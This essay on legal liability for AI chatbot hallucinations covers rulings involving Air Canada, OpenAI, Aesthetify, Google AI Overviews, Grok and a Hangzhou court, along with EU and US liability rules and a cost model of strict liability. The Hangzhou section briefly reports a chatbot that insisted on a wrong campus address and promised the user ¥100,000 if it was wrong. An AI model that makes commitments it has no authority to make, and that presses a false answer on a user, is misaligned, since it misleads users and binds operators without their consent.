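The case is a less certain guide to liability for language models than its fame suggests. Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the wrong answer may have come from an outdated script. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. It also relied on contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether such terms could have protected it. Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts.

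### A journalist who didn't believe the answer

Defamation law covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, and American law generally requires the victim to show that the publisher was at fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably false. Since nobody at the provider reads a chatbot's answer before it appears, actual malice is very hard to prove for a first hallucination. It might be easier if the provider had received a complaint and let the system repeat the statement.

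In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The summary included an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters, who then sued OpenAI in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial.

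Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the order at length. Cason gave three reasons, each sufficient to defeat the claim:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, and he established within 90 minutes that it had done so here.
- Walters hadn't shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he didn't rebut an expert who described its efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading.
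- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he hadn't asked for the retraction that he needed to request before claiming punitive damages.

The warnings mattered to the first two reasons. According to OpenAI's court filing, a notice under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." AEI, a Washington think tank, says ChatGPT also warned Riehl that it couldn't open the link he gave it. The result might have been different for a reader without his experience, or for one who saw no such warning.

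Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would hallucinate. This is the simplest form of the general-foresight reply to Matthias. Cason rejected it, reasoning that it would make OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful the company was, which is strict liability rather than negligence. So showing that a company foresaw errors isn't enough to prove negligence, and the victim also has to identify a precaution the company should have taken.

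Walters's case was so weak that it does not rule out stronger claims. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* covers other suits over AI answers, including one by Wolf River Electric, a solar company, and one by the activist Robby Starbuck that ended in a settlement.

### Two German courts and the "autonomous" chatbot

On 12 May 2026, OLG Hamm, a higher regional court in western Germany, ruled on an argument close to Matthias's. The defendant, Aesthetify, is a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked in April 2025 whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot on its website answered yes and offered an appointment. In later answers it gave them two other specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the website had never claimed otherwise.

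A consumer association sued Aesthetify under unfair competition law. Aesthetify replied that the chatbot worked autonomously and that no human had decided on its answers. Aesthetify also said it couldn't have foreseen the answers because an outside firm had trained the chatbot only on accurate material.

The judges treated the chatbot as a technical tool that Aesthetify had chosen to use. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter, which the judges took as proof that it had enough control over the chatbot. They also held it responsible for its contractor's work. They found that it should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the chatbot to hallucinate a reply. They did not decide what would happen if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question.

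Aesthetify has to stop making the claims and pay the association €260 for its warning letter. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Sixteen days later, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. Someone had searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and associated it with subscription traps run by unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

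The publisher and one of its subsidiaries complained on 2 February. Google pointed them to an online form, and on 24 February it asked for more information. A search on 10 February had produced a similar overview.

German law gives search engines some protection from liability because they only help people find what others have written. The judges held that this protection didn't apply to the overview, which was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They added that the victims would otherwise not have been fully protected, since the linked websites had never made the false claim and couldn't be sued for it, and Google would have had to act only on obvious violations.

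The court banned most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but didn't award damages. German law allows this kind of injunction even when the defendant isn't at fault, whereas damages normally require fault, so the ruling doesn't make Google pay for every false overview. The judges considered, but didn't decide, whether Google's duty to check might begin only after somebody complains, as somebody had in this case. Google said it planned to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026).

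In a similar earlier injunction, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from falsely claiming that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a user in China asked a chatbot about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted on its answer, offered ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and suggested suing at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for ¥9,999, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*.

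The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the ruling is final because neither side appealed (Liang, *Hangzhou AI hallucination case*). The judges held that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't act as the company's agent, so its promise didn't bind the company. They also classed the chatbot as a service, so China's strict product liability didn't apply and the user had to show fault. According to Cai, in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, they found no fault because the company had displayed warnings and used safeguards against hallucination, and the user hadn't shown actual harm.

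This is consistent with the rulings against Air Canada and Aesthetify, because all of these courts refused to treat the chatbot as someone who could take on legal obligations. In Canada, that meant Air Canada was responsible for its website. In Hangzhou, it also meant that nobody had made the promise.

Chinese courts have been stricter when wrong answers damage someone's reputation. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that Nanjing's intermediate court held a provider liable for false information about an individual, though it did not adopt strict liability. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes a court ordering the search company Baidu to apologize after its AI system falsely reported that a lawyer had a criminal conviction. The two reports may describe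 the same case. The OECD summary is labeled as AI-generated, so it needs checking too.

### What a disclaimer can do

A disclaimer can help a provider by making readers less likely to take an answer as fact, and by serving as evidence that the company was careful. The first helped OpenAI in Georgia, and the second also helped the provider in Hangzhou. In Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), the legal scholar Xue Jun similarly says that it would be unrealistic to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything a model generates, but that they owe users a warning.

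Disclaimers are a much weaker defense against claims from people who never saw them. Verlagshaus24 hadn't asked Google anything, and a warning to the searcher doesn't repair its reputation if the searcher believes the answer anyway. Terms of use have the same limit. OpenAI's terms require users to "take ultimate responsibility" for what they publish, which can settle who is responsible between OpenAI and the user but can't by itself remove a third party's claim.

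Google and Aesthetify also argued that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. The judges in Hamm saw no evidence for this and thought that many consumers trust machines more than people. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted. The Munich judges similarly said that an overview would lose much of its use if people had to check every link. They compared it to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it.

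The experiments on reliance show that many people never open a source, which supports the German judges more than it supports Google. Goldman notes that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat defamation claims, such lawsuits have no prospect of success. Any provider could then protect itself with a one-sentence disclaimer, even if it did nothing about the errors.

### Provider, deployer and user

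Responsibility is easier to divide if one asks who could have prevented the particular error, and how easily. Only the provider can change how the model is trained, and it is in the best position to measure how often the model is wrong. The deployer knows which questions its customers will ask and has the correct answers on file. Air Canada, for example, can test its chatbot every morning on twenty questions about its refund policy, which OpenAI can't be expected to know.

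Courts have so far mostly let customers sue the company that runs the website. DLA Piper (2026) compares the Hamm and Air Canada decisions and sees signs that judges won't treat a chatbot's statements differently from the rest of a website. The company can try to recover the money from its supplier if their contract allows it. Google had no supplier to pass the claim to because it both made the AI system and offered it to the public.

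How much a user must check depends on who the user is. Moffatt could rely on an airline's account of its own fares. A lawyer who files an invented case, however, can expect a sanction, because checking citations is part of the job. The pending health suits against OpenAI fall between these cases, because the users had no professional duty to check but had general warnings that the chatbot could be wrong.

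### Is an answer a product?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must compensate people harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. The definition of a product now includes software, and the explanatory notes at the start of the directive (the recitals) give AI systems as an example. Member states must write the rules into national law. In June, *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation* (van Hövell, 2026) still described Germany's version as a government draft.

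It is uncertain whether a wrong answer counts as a product defect. The recital that includes AI systems as products also states that "Information is not, however, to be considered a product", and gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. A chatbot's answer is arguably information, like a sentence in an e-book. But one could also argue that the answer is what the software does, so a chatbot that recommends fatal doses is defective in the same way as a faulty dose calculator.

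A 2021 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice under the old directive supports the first reading. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the advice was a service separate from the printed paper, so the newspaper wasn't a defective product. The comparison with a language model is imperfect, because the model produces the advice rather than just carrying it, and its provider can retrain it to give different advice. The second reading seems more sensible for a system sold to give medical advice, but a court will have to settle the question.

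Even if answers are covered, most of the cases above would fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not Moffatt's airfare or a publisher's reputation. It could matter a great deal to someone who took a wrong dose. A court could order the company to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if one was likely but technical complexity made it too difficult to prove. The company couldn't exclude liability in its terms of use, but a warning might affect how much safety people were entitled to expect.

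The directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but states can limit it. The defence would be hard to use for hallucination in general, which providers themselves warn about.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out Aesthetify's main defence, but the victim must still prove the rest of the claim. Utah passed a narrower rule for consumer protection cases in 2024. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects under federal law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers from some suits when a professional such as a doctor uses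 their system, if the developers publish how it works and where it fails.

### For and against strict liability

Strict liability makes the provider or deployer pay for harm whether or not it was careful. Its supporters argue that this puts the cost on whoever can reduce the errors. Victims also don't have to show what precautions a careful company would take. Walters failed to show this, and doing so mostly depends on information that the companies hold. Goldman points out that relying on industry practice is also a problem because a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the standard by which courts will judge it.

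The Hangzhou judges warned that strict liability could hold back innovation, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*. A more specific objection is that a provider would pay for all the harm its answers do but receive only a small part of the benefit, so it might stop giving answers that are useful on balance.

Suppose a health chatbot answers a million questions a year. Each answer is worth $5 to the user and earns the provider 50 cents. One answer in a thousand does $2,000 of harm. An extra check would cost $300,000 a year and prevent half the harm. The figures are invented, and they leave out other running costs.

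| Provider's choice | Net benefit to everyone | Provider's profit if it pays nothing | Provider's profit if it pays for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without the check | $3.0 million | $0.5 million | −$1.5 million |
| Answer with the check | $3.7 million | $0.2 million | −$0.8 million |
| Don't answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering with the check is best for everyone together, but neither rule leads the provider to do it. The provider skips the check to save money if it never has to pay for injuries, and closes the service if it always does. A negligence rule would give the best result if courts treated skipping the check as negligent, but they would first have to learn that the check exists and what it costs. Even then, 500 injured people would get nothing. Under strict liability, the provider could instead stay open by charging about $1.30 per answer, much less than an answer is worth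 to its users, but people are used to getting these answers free.

Aesthetify's repair is a small example of how companies may react to liability. Its new filter suppresses the German word for a medical specialist altogether. The company had advertised that some of its doctors, at least in the past, held specialist titles, so the chatbot presumably can't give patients that correct information either. Developers face the same trade-off when they train a model with a high penalty for errors.

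The objection is much weaker when a company's chatbot answers questions about the company itself. An airline can easily check its fares, and it benefits when a customer gets the right answer and buys a ticket. If the risk of paying for wrong answers led Air Canada to replace its chatbot's answers on refunds with a link to the policy, customers would lose little. People could lose much more if the same risk led a general chatbot to stop answering questions, including those about symptoms they can't afford to take to a doctor.
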